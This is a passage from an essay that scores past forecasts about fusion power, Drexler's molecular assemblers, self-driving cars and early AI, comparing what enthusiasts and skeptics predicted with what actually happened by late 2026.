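ITER, a giant international tokamak under construction in France, is designed to produce ten times as much fusion power as its heating systems supply. In 1997 Robert Hirsch, who had initiated the 1976 plan, co-wrote *Fusion Research with a Future*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology that criticized an earlier, larger ITER design and put its construction time at about a decade. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected the first plasma in 2016. In 2016 they moved it to 2025, and in 2024 they announced that research would begin in 2034, with deuterium-tritium operation in 2039. Each time, the planned start was about ten years away, as has happened with other very large construction projects.

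Private companies promise to move much faster. In 2018 Robert Mumgaard, head of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said he thought the company could put fusion power "on the grid in 15 years," as quoted on the blog Fabius Maximus. Commonwealth planned to reach breakeven in its SPARC tokamak by 2025 and later moved the date to 2027. Helion uses pulsed magnets and plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3 to reduce the number of neutrons. In 2021 it said its Polaris machine would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, but it also missed its date. In 2023 it signed a contract to supply Microsoft with electricity from a plant of at least 50 megawatts, due to start in 2028.

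| Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF: ignition | September 2012 | Reached in December 2022 | 0.81 |
| ITER, 2006: first plasma | 2016 | Missed | 0.81 |
| ITER, 2016: first plasma | 2025 | Missed | 0.81 |
| ITER, 2024: deuterium-tritium operation | 2039 | Open | – |
| Commonwealth: SPARC breakeven, first date | 2025 | Missed | 0.81 |
| Commonwealth: SPARC breakeven, revised date | 2027 | Open | – |
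| Helion, 2021: net electricity from Polaris | 2024 | Missed | 0.81 |
| Helion, 2023: power for Microsoft | 2028 | Open | – |
| Commonwealth, 2018: power on the grid | 2033 | Open | Not scored, hedged |
| Lidsky, 1983: nobody will want a deuterium-tritium reactor | None | Open | – |

None of the fusion milestones in the forecasts scored here was reached by the forecast date, so the skeptical forecasts were all right and the optimistic ones all wrong. However, the forecasts aren't a random sample, and many depended on the same few machines. The skeptics' perfect record is also weak evidence about the next ten years.

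Enthusiasts say the situation has changed. Columbia Engineering's *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* cites better magnets, NIF's ignition and private money as reasons to expect pilot plants on a "decadal timescale," but adds that this isn't a promise of exactly ten years. SPARC's revised date will be an early test of the case for better magnets. If Commonwealth meets it, the company will have demonstrated breakeven but will still have to build a plant that runs reliably and sells electricity at a price people will pay.

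## Nanotechnology: the machines that were not built

The word "nanotechnology" now covers almost any work with structures smaller than about 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre). When the American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised it in the 1980s, he used it much more narrowly, for machines that would build things by placing molecules in exact, programmed positions. Nobody has built such a machine. Critics who said it would take a long time have been right so far, but forty years without one doesn't prove other critics' claim that it could never work.

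### What Drexler proposed

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler observed that people have always shaped materials in bulk, by pounding, chipping and cooking them. Even chipmakers saw silicon into slices and pattern it with stencils and light. He proposed a machine called an assembler instead. In a passage reproduced in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a tape directs a tiny arm, and conveyors bring it molecules. The arm moves each piece to an unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction bonds it in place. The arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human one, and Drexler expected it to move roughly that many times faster.

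A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so a single assembler placing a billion atoms a second would need 1.6 million years to build a one-gram object. Finishing in a day would take nearly 600 million assemblers. Drexler therefore wanted assemblers that could copy themselves, since 30 doublings would turn one machine into a billion. He also warned that such machines could threaten life on Earth.

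Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes desktop factories in which computer-controlled devices join small parts into larger ones. The smallest devices would carry out mechanosynthesis, controlling chemical reactions by mechanically positioning the molecules. One proposed step appears in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley, his best-known critic. To add carbon, a tool would push a reactive fragment into a strained double bond on the workpiece. The tool would then twist 90 degrees to break part of its own bond to the fragment, and pull away to break the rest.

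### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and water

The critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. He had entered nanotechnology after reading *Engines of Creation*. In his 2001 Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, he asked how soon Drexler's robots would arrive and answered "never."

In an article that Hal Finney (2001) excerpted at length online, Smalley argued that inserting one atom also disturbs the atoms around it, so a robot would need a finger to control each of them. He said that fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit together into a space about a nanometre wide, and too sticky, because the atom being moved may bond to the finger and not come off.

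Drexler replied in 2003 that his machines had no such fingers and would, much like enzymes, position whole molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. This answers the fat-fingers objection, at least against his technical designs. But he overstated his case when he claimed that his proposal had always been about molecules and not individual atoms, because the 1986 passage describes the arm building "atom by atom (or group by group)."

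He only partly answered the problem of sticky fingers. The twist-and-pull step is a way to let go, but it had been calculated, not tested in an experiment. Researchers had already moved metal atoms across smooth metal surfaces with a scanning probe, a very sharp needle that can also image atoms, which shows that a tool can sometimes release an atom where its operator wants it. However, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) notes that the resulting structures are weakly bonded and stable only at very low temperatures.

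Smalley next objected that an assembler using something like an enzyme would need a liquid to work in, and that if the liquid was water, it could not make silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes and no liquid, because conveyors would bring the molecules together, and that chemists already make semiconductors and diamond by methods such as vapour deposition. Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water was also too strong. The National Research Council gives the example of the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, which works in a strong electric field at an interface rather than in ordinary watery surroundings. Smalley therefore did not show that an assembler needs a liquid, but Drexler had no working machine to show that it could operate dry.

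Smalley's best objection was that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. He had explained this in a 1997 interview with Pescovitz, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. Up to 20 nearby atoms may matter in a reaction, and each can move in three directions, which makes up to 60 motions to control. A robot arm directly controls only a few. Drexler proposed choosing molecules that react reliably and keeping them away from everything else. Smalley doubted that this would leave more than "a very, very short list" of usable reactions. Neither man could settle the point, because nobody had tested enough reactions.

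Reliability matters because a product may require an enormous number of steps. If each step fails with probability p, the chance that N steps all succeed is:

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

If a product takes a million steps to build, an error rate of one per million steps leaves 37% of products perfect, and a rate of one per 10,000 leaves practically none. Drexler expected error rates as low as those of digital switches, with spare parts to cover failures, but again he relied on theory.

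Smalley had been less absolute in the 1997 interview. He said the arm would need a catalyst or enzyme at its tip, "and then I think you can do it." He also said there was no sensible way of telling when the field would take off.

### Dates for the assembler

Drexler was reluctant to give dates. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked what he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology received the kind of support biotechnology had. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast a research program would progress. He then said fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

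The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, later collected several other forecasts. The blog Idle Words (2003) reported the fifty-year estimate from one of Drexler's talks.

| Forecast | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986: under fifty years | 2036 | Open | – |
| Drexler, 1992: fifteen years "would not be surprising" | 2007 | None | Not scored, hedged |
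| Drexler, 1994: plan on 20 years if counting on the benefits | 2014 | None | Not scored, planning advice |
| Drexler, 1994: plan on 10 years if worried about competitors | 2004 | None | Not scored, planning advice |
| Smalley, 2001: never | None | Open | – |
| Drexler, 2003: perhaps within fifty years | 2053 | Open | Not scored, hedged |
| Kurzweil, 2005: 2025 the most likely year | 2025 | None | Wrong, not scored |
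| Kurzweil, 2005: widespread use in manufacturing by the late 2020s | 2029 | Open | – |
| James Burke, science historian, 2013: everyone owns one | 2042 | Open | – |

Unhedged promises for 2007, 2014 and 2025 would each have scored 0.81. The enthusiasts avoided bad scores by hedging, but anyone who had planned around those dates would still have been disappointed. The skeptics were vague too. A *New York Times* reviewer of Drexler's 1986 book correctly predicted that it would be "a long time" before nanotechnology was working, but he gave no date.

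Around 2018, the Foresight Institute wondered whether nanotechnology always appears to be about 20 years away. Drexler's estimates don't fit that pattern, because they went from under fifty years to fifteen, and later back to perhaps fifty.

### The 2006 review

Two days after the debate appeared in print, a new US law ordered a review of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules join up by themselves, as water molecules do in an ice crystal, so the law did not mention the machines Drexler had in mind. The National Research Council's committee quickly concluded that self-assembly worked for materials and simple devices, and then took up the broader question of Drexler's machines.

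The committee found the assembler hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but the speed, error rate and efficiency that such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space rockets, which engineers eventually built, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. The comparison therefore doesn't settle whether an assembler can be built.

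The committee wrote that the proposed structures might be easy to build, but only with tools that did not yet exist. George Whitesides, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had made the same complaint years earlier, comparing the discussion to planning car production in a world without lathes or drill presses. He thought the devices might work if someone could build them.

The committee did offer one rough date, for a different route to atomic precision. At the time, chipmakers could print wires 90 nanometres wide. If that width halved every five years, eight halvings would bring it to atomic size, about 0.35 nanometres, in about 40 years. The committee did not promise that the trend would last, and it warned that silicon transistors would stop working before they got that small.

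### The trillion-dollar market

Governments were meanwhile making forecasts about a much broader kind of nanotechnology. In 2000 a report from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) estimated that the world market would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. The NSF helped pay for a later study by the consultancy Lux Research, which found, according to Lab Manager, that revenue had passed $1 trillion in 2013, and the forecast was declared a success two years early.

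Whether the forecast came true depends on what counts as nanotechnology.

| What the figure includes | Year | Amount | Score for the NSF forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full price of products containing nanotechnology (Lux) | 2013 | Over $1 trillion | 0.01 |
| A narrower count of nanotechnology products (BCC Research) | 2014 | About $26 billion | 0.81 |
| Basic nanomaterials alone (Lux, forecast) | 2014 | $13 billion | 0.81, if the forecast was about right |

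The second figure comes from BCC Research's *Nanotechnology* (2014), and the third from Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers*. Even if BCC's total had grown by half in 2015, it would still have been below $40 billion.

Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains why estimates of the nanotechnology market are so large. If a $100 dose of a drug contains ten cents' worth of nanomaterial, the estimate includes all $100. It can also include the full price of a car that has one nanoparticle component. In Lux's figures for 2004, quoted in the National Research Council's *Economic Impact* (2006), 92% of the $158 billion total came from established materials and processes, including microchips with features smaller than 100 nanometres. Companies had used some of these processes for decades.

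The NSF forecast originally covered products in which nanotechnology plays a key role. That test is reasonable for a new drug that only works as a nanoparticle, but not for a car with one nanoparticle component. Without a list of qualifying products fixed in 2000, the fairest verdict is that the forecast can't be scored.

Some forecasts fail even under a generous definition. Lux predicted $2.6 trillion in product revenue for 2014, but it estimated that 2013 revenue was a little over $1 trillion. Revenue would have had to more than double in a year to meet the forecast.

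None of these totals is evidence for the assembler, which the market reports left out.

### What exists in 2026

Researchers can now design strands of DNA that fold into boxes, tubes and simple moving arms. They can also place single phosphorus atoms in silicon. They use a scanning probe to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from a protective layer, leaving gaps where the phosphorus can enter. David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester has made a molecule with a switchable arm that can be set to produce any of four versions of a chemical product. Proteins designed with software could supply other parts for molecular machines.

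Each of these does part of what Drexler described, but none comes close to doing all of it. DNA and protein structures mostly form in water and are held together largely by weak bonds. Scanning probes can work with stronger materials, but slowly and usually on a single surface. A probe that placed one atom a second would need more than a quadrillion years to build a gram of carbon. No existing device can build a wide range of products and also copy itself.

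### "Impossible" and "not soon"

Living cells contain molecular machines that follow instructions, and cells copy themselves, so molecular manufacturing in that broad sense is clearly possible. The dispute is about whether machines could do it mechanically, without water, and with a much wider range of materials.

To prove such machines impossible, Smalley would have had to show that every design breaks a law of nature or runs into some other unavoidable limit, but his argument about fingers ruled out only one design. Drexler's case that they could be built was also incomplete, because a calculation that a structure would be stable doesn't show how to make it or how long that will take.

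In his open letter, Drexler quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, while those who call it impossible are probably wrong. The early dates for assemblers fit the first half of that remark, but nobody knows yet whether the second half applies. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on Overcoming Bias written 27 years after Drexler's 1986 book, the economist Robin Hanson guessed that roughly 10–30% of the necessary progress had been made. At a constant pace, all of it would take between 90 and 270 years, counting from 1986.

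For Muehlhauser's hypothesis, that enthusiasts judge feasibility well but expect things too early, the case supports only the part about dates.

### A machine that few people paid for

Drexler wrote in 2003 that the belief that assemblers were infeasible had held back American work on them. He wanted a coordinated engineering effort. The New Atlantis argued in 2004 that when politicians discussed nanotechnology's industrial potential, they had Drexler's vision in mind, not products like stain-free trousers. But most public money went to other kinds of nanotechnology. Smalley, for example, directed a new $33 million research center at Rice, according to MIT Technology Review.

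As with fusion, a lack of funding doesn't excuse a forecast that gave an unconditional date, but it does affect how much we can infer about feasibility from the missing machines. Suppose someone in 1986 thought there was a 50% chance that assemblers were possible. If they were possible, a well-funded program had a 40% chance of building one by 2026, and scattered research had a 3% chance. Failure should then lower the 50% to about 38% if there was a well-funded program, but only to about 49% if there was just scattered research. These numbers are invented, but they show why the absence of a machine that few people tried to build is a poor test of the forecast that it could never be built.

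Funding and feasibility are related, though. Investors and agencies may have stayed away because the early steps looked too hard, and they may have been right.

Drexler's 2003 plan can be tested in stages. He suggested first making molecular machines in liquid by self-assembly, then using them to gain some control over where reactions happen, and finally building machines with greater control. Biologists and chemists had their own reasons to fund the first stage, and it has gone fairly well. The second has produced only small demonstrations. In 2006 the National Research Council recommended identifying the critical early experiments and running proof-of-principle studies. If well-funded teams repeatedly failed at these, that would count against Drexler much more than the absence of an assembler does now.

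## Self-driving cars: each side wrong in turn

Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in 15 American cities, while the assembler and the fusion power plant still don't exist. Skeptics and enthusiasts both misjudged when driverless cars would arrive. In 2004 two prominent economists gave driving in traffic as an example of work that computers were unlikely to take over, and by 2010 Google's cars were doing it under supervision. Companies then promised driverless cars for 2017 to 2021 and missed nearly every date.

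### The left turn

Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued in *The New Division of Labor* (2004) that computers are good at work that programmers can reduce to rules. As a contrasting example, they described a truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic and wrote that "it is hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that could replicate the driver's behaviour.

The evidence at the time supported the skeptics. In March 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a robot vehicle that could complete a course of about 142 miles in the Mojave Desert. The best one traveled a little over 7 miles. But in October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford's won in just under seven hours.

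Neither desert course had traffic. DARPA held the next race in November 2007 on the streets of a former air base in California, where the robots had to share the road with each other and with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists finished. One of the qualifying tests included a left turn across moving traffic, the maneuver Levy and Murnane had used as their example. In October 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles, with trained drivers ready to take over.

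Levy and Murnane gave no date, so they get no score. A flat "not by 2010" would have scored 0.81 if supervised driving counts, and 0.01 if the driver's seat had to be empty. Levy and Murnane's view is weak evidence that most experts were wrong, because they were two economists and the engineers who entered the races obviously thought the problem worth attempting.

### The promised years

In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said people could "count on one hand the number of years" until ordinary people could experience self-driving cars. Carmakers soon announced their own dates. A company's stated target counts here as a forecast with 90% probability, as the genome project's timetable did.

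| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can experience it within five years | 2017 | Test rides for the public near Phoenix, with safety drivers | 0.01, or 0.81 if the driver's seat must be empty |
| Nissan, 2013: "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" | 2020 | Driver assistance only | 0.81 |
| BMW, 2016: "Fully Autonomous Driving to Streets" | 2021 | None | 0.81 |
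| Ford, 2016: "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" | 2021 | None | 0.81 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016: Los Angeles to New York "without the need for a single touch" | End of 2017 | No such drive | Wrong, not scored (he only felt "pretty good" about the goal) |
| General Motors, 2017: driverless taxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | None | 0.81 |
| Waymo, 2018: a self-driving taxi service this year | 2018 | Launched in December, with backup drivers | 0.01, or 0.81 if the driver's seat must be empty |
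| Musk, 2019: "next year for sure", with "over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | None | 0.81 |

Waymo began as Google's car project and is now a separate company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In 2018 it said it would buy up to 20,000 Jaguars, to be built in the first two years of production, starting in 2020. That forecast can't be scored, because "up to" sets no minimum. In October 2026 Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). If it succeeds, its fleet will reach that size about five years late.

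A larger set of predictions had much the same result. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) reproduces a 2017 list of 20 predictions by major executives. Eighteen had come due by the end of 2025, and by Brooks's count none had come true, even late. He uses a strict definition of self-driving, and under a looser one a few might count as having come true late.

### Which car, where, and with whose help

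SAE International, an engineering body, defines the usual levels of automation. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a human has to watch the road. At Level 3 the human can stop watching but must take over when the car prompts them. A Level 4 car needs no human to take over as long as it stays within set limits, such as a mapped area or fair weather. Level 5 has no such limits.

Suppose someone predicted "driverless taxis by the end of 2020." Each added condition changes the verdict.

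| What "driverless taxis" must mean | When it happened | Verdict on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Rides with a safety driver in the car | By 2018 | Right |
| Nobody in the driver's seat, open to the public, in one suburban area | October 2020, near Phoenix | Right, by under three months |
| Paid rides in a dense city, at night and in good weather | 2022, San Francisco | Wrong |
| Freeway trips for ordinary customers | 2025 | Wrong |
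| No remote human help | Not yet | Wrong |
| Any road and any weather (Level 5) | Not yet | Wrong |

Snow would be another condition. Brooks noted in January 2026 that none of the ten cities where Waymo offered service or had announced it for that year regularly gets much snow.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Rodney Brooks published a set of dated forecasts, which he has graded every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01* he explained that he made them in response to "an immense amount of hype," including fears that truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. Brooks says he was too optimistic overall. Most of his forecasts can't show this, because they say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year and so fail only if it happens early.

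| Brooks's forecast, January 2018 | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No freeway lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021 | None | 0.01 |
| No such lane with fast, closely spaced, communicating cars before 2024 | None | 0.01 |
| No driverless taxis in a major US city before 2021, even with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Waymo, Phoenix suburbs, October 2020 | 0.01, or 0.81 if suburbs count |
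| No driverless package delivery in part of a major US city before 2023 | The company Nuro began delivering pizzas in part of Houston in 2021 | 0.01, or 0.81 if pizzas count |
| No driverless taxis in 10 major US cities before 2025 | Waymo served 3 | 0.01 |
| No driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | 15 cities in October 2026 | Open |
| No driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032 | Waymo, San Francisco, by the end of 2024 | 0.81, or open if remote help disqualifies it |

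His mean score is 0.01 on the readings kindest to him and 0.41 on the harshest.

The last forecast matters most. Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" what he had predicted, eight years early. He didn't count the forecast as a miss, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo handles pick-ups and drop-offs less flexibly than a human driver. He says Level 4 rules out such help, but SAE's 2021 definitions allow a remote person to advise a Level 4 car, but not drive it.

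Brooks has also applied the rule unevenly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in mid-2026, he agreed to count services with remote operators towards his 50-city forecast and declared it correct 18 months early. If remote help is acceptable for that forecast, it should be acceptable for the 2032 one too. His complaint about pick-ups has some merit, since Waymo chooses the meeting point and rarely drops him right at his house. But a passenger can order an empty car to take them across San Francisco. That is close enough to what he said would not happen before 2032 that 0.81 seems the fairer score.

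Brooks also wrote that remote staff are believed to step in every few miles. California's figures for the third quarter of 2026 suggest they do so much less often. Waymo's cars stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in 33.3 million miles, or once every 206 miles (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That count may leave out help given without a stop.

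His early call on the 50 cities will probably hold. He expected Waymo to reach ten in 2026 and thought it couldn't then quintuple in a year. It had 15 by late October and listed 15 more as "up next," so launching in all of them would bring it to only 30. But the result also depends on how one counts cities, because Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale are all among the 100 biggest and Waymo serves them as part of Phoenix. It's safer to leave the forecast open until the end of 2027.

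A newer forecast by Brooks has fared worse. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla's planned taxis without steering wheels were "years away from any realistic deployment." That December, Kothari reported in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla was running the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, in Austin and Dallas.

### From demonstration to service

Ten years passed between Google's announcement and Waymo's first driverless service for the public, and six more before Waymo reached 15 cities.

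Rare events caused part of the delay. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights. The cars sometimes sent requests for human confirmation before crossing, and so many arrived at once that staff fell behind, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo paused the service. Engineers could have tested one car at a dark light many times without finding this problem, because it only appears when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

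It also takes a great deal of driving to prove that a car is safe. If human drivers cause r deaths per mile, the chance that an equally dangerous car would drive n miles without a death is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

If human drivers have r fatal crashes per mile, a car that is equally safe has a chance of about e^(−rn) of driving n miles without one. To be 95% confident that a self-driving car is no worse than a human, this chance must fall to 5%, so the car must drive ln 20 / r miles, or about 3/r, without a fatal crash. Using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND estimated in 2016 that this would take 275 million miles, or about 12 years for 100 test cars driving day and night. Waymo's cars had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but people have died in crashes involving them, which raises the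 distance required. Companies therefore have to rely mostly on less severe crashes, which happen often enough to compare.

Regulators can also stop a service that already works. In October 2023, a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors ended the taxi program in December 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that skeptics might feel "ultimately validated" by the removal of robotaxis from the streets. That was premature, because Waymo kept operating and later expanded.

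Waymo opens each city in steps. In Dallas, it started with people on a waiting list in February 2026 and let anyone ride from August (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026). In August it was still testing at one airport and had not yet started driverless tests on the city's freeways. Waymo also sometimes has to reverse a step, as it did in May 2026, when it stopped using freeways after several safety incidents. It began returning to them at the end of July.

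Driverless cars still need human labour. Waymo needs people to clean and charge its cars, and Brooks describes gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

### The position in late 2026

*Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week by February 2026. In September it gave about 357,000 a week in California alone. California accounted for about 56% of Waymo's driverless miles in the second quarter. If its share of rides was the same in September, Waymo gave roughly 640,000 rides a week nationally that month.

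It isn't yet clear that robotaxis are a good business. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other ventures lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. In California, Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles that quarter without a rider.

The safety record is the strongest part of the enthusiasts' case. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its cities (about 3 instead of about 58), and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. These are the company's own comparisons, though Quartz (2026) notes that the research has passed peer review and that Waymo reports its crashes to federal authorities. Quartz also notes that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply to other roads.

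Tesla is far behind but catching up. It launched its Austin service in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, and the fleet had at least seven accidents by that October. The following August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the employees appeared to be gone.

In October Musk said the race with Waymo "was never a real contest," comparing Tesla's best week in Austin with Waymo's weekly average there from April to June (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Tesla's cars drove 438,000 miles without a safety monitor in that week, while Waymo had averaged 406,000 a week. Across the country, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, while Waymo had averaged 3.9 million a week.

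### Forecasts for 2027 and 2030

The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives two forecasts of the share of US ride-hailing trips that cars at Level 4 or above will provide. That share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, median | 7.3% | – |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2.2% | 17.3% |

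Mayland, who was picked for his accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, assumed that the share would double every year. He expected regulation and the work of launching city by city to slow its growth. The experts' median forecast implies that it will triple every year.

So far the growth looks more like doubling. Waymo was giving about 150,000 rides a week in late 2024, so 640,000 a week would be about 1.2% of trips if the whole market had stayed the same size. Doubling would put the share at 1.1% at the end of 2026, and tripling at 2.4%. This leaves out Tesla and the smaller services. Waymo first announced a fleet of 20,000 cars in 2018. If it does reach that size by the end of 2027, and each car gives as many rides as now, its share would be close to 6%, much nearer the experts' figure than Mayland's.

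## AI from 1956 to 2021: early promises, early dismissals

Historians usually date the field of AI to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within a few years, some of its founders were forecasting machines that could do almost anything a person can, and their dates were badly wrong. Their critics were mostly right about the programs of the time, but some also predicted what digital computers could never do, and those predictions were much less accurate.

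### The founders' dates

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, gave a talk he had written with Allen Newell. They had built a program that proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints four predictions Simon made in the talk for the next ten years. A computer would become world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Psychologists would express most of their theories as programs, or as "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs."

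The reprint leaves out the last six words of that quotation. Without them the forecast could hardly fail, since almost any theory written in ordinary language is a qualitative statement. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quoted the full sentence in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

Dreyfus also checked the predictions against results. In October 1960 Simon and Newell's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. A reviewer had claimed that another program found a geometry proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the theorem was one of the first in Euclid and that Pappus had published the same proof in about 300 AD.

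Simon's most quoted forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their original texts, dates it to 1960. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. That defence is weak because, in economics, people can have a comparative advantage in a job even if machines are better at every job, as long as the machines' lead is smallest there. Simon made a bold claim about what machines would be able to do and a much more cautious one about how they would be used, and the cautious one held up well. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois,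 2002) treats Simon's essay as a vision of the machine-aided economy that people and computers later built together.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm." He probably did not make the more extreme forecast that *Life* magazine attributed to him in 1970, of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher who had spent time with the reporter said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a Stanford robot could explore the Moon for months unaided, although the robot could barely travel down a straight corridor.

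I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1994, give or take ten years. Over those eight years, his forecast slipped by 16 years.

| Forecast | Deadline | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 | 0.81 |
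| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | None | 0.81 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music of considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | Depends which critics count | Not scored |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories are programs, or about programs | 1967 | Only some | 0.81 |
| Herbert Gelernter, builder of the geometry program, 1960: interesting theorems in number theory | 1963 | None | 0.81 |
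| Simon, 1960: machines capable of any work | 1980 | Not capable | 0.81 |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass us in our lifetime | His death in 2016 | Had not | Wrong, not scored |
| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" this century | 2000 | None | At least 0.25 |
| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved within a generation | About 1997 | Not solved | 0.81 |
| Minsky, 1970: three to eight years | 1978 | None | Void, he denied saying it |

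Simon had some reason for his forecast about music. A computer at the University of Illinois was already composing in 1957, and he said a competent judge found the results aesthetically interesting.

### Dreyfus on the programs and on the computers

Dreyfus looked at game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and found quick success on simple tasks followed by diminishing returns. US agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but good automatic translation still looked remote. He thought the programs lacked abilities that people rely on. A chess player notices a promising part of the board before calculating any moves, whereas a program had to search through explicit possibilities, whose number grows exponentially. People can also pick out what is essential in a problem and leave a word's meaning partly open until the context settles it.

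Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's critique to be poor, but after reading it he judged what Dreyfus wrote about the methods of the 1960s largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons." Dreyfus also sorted intelligent activity into four areas and judged what digital computers could do in each.

| Area | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict on digital computers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Suitable | Right |
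| Simple formal systems | Tic-tac-toe, checkers | Suitable | Right |
| Complex formal systems | Chess, Go | Suitable only to a small extent | Wrong |
| Everyday, non-formal activity | Translating in context, recognising distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" | Wrong |

Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that when he wrote "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of the day. Dreyfus's text only partly supports this. He accepted that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but thought this impossible in practice, and he wrote that machines for everyday activity "could not be digital computers." He preferred a suggestion by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for a computer in which no single component does an easily described job. Modern neural networks fit that description fairly well, but they run on digital computers.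 Dreyfus had a good idea of what was missing but wrongly concluded that it required a different kind of machine.

The MIT mathematician Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that when Dreyfus couldn't imagine how an algorithm would do a job, he took this as a reason to believe that none could. The objection was fair, and Bickerton had made much the same mistake about rockets, but Simon's forecasts still missed their ten-year deadlines. Dreyfus gave no dates, so he gets no score.

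### Lighthill's report

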